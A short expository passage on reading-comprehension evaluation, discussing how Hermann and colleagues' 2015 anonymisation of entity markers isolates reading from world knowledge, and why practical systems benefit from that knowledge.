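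Whether a loss of knowledge is acceptable depends on the task. If the text contains everything needed for the answer, as in a question about a passage, a model loses little by not knowing who the people are. However, an editor searching for every article about Khashoggi needs a system with that knowledge. Hermann and colleagues shuffled their markers in 2015 because they wanted to measure reading, but they noted that a system for practical use would do better with all the information available, including which words tend to occur together.
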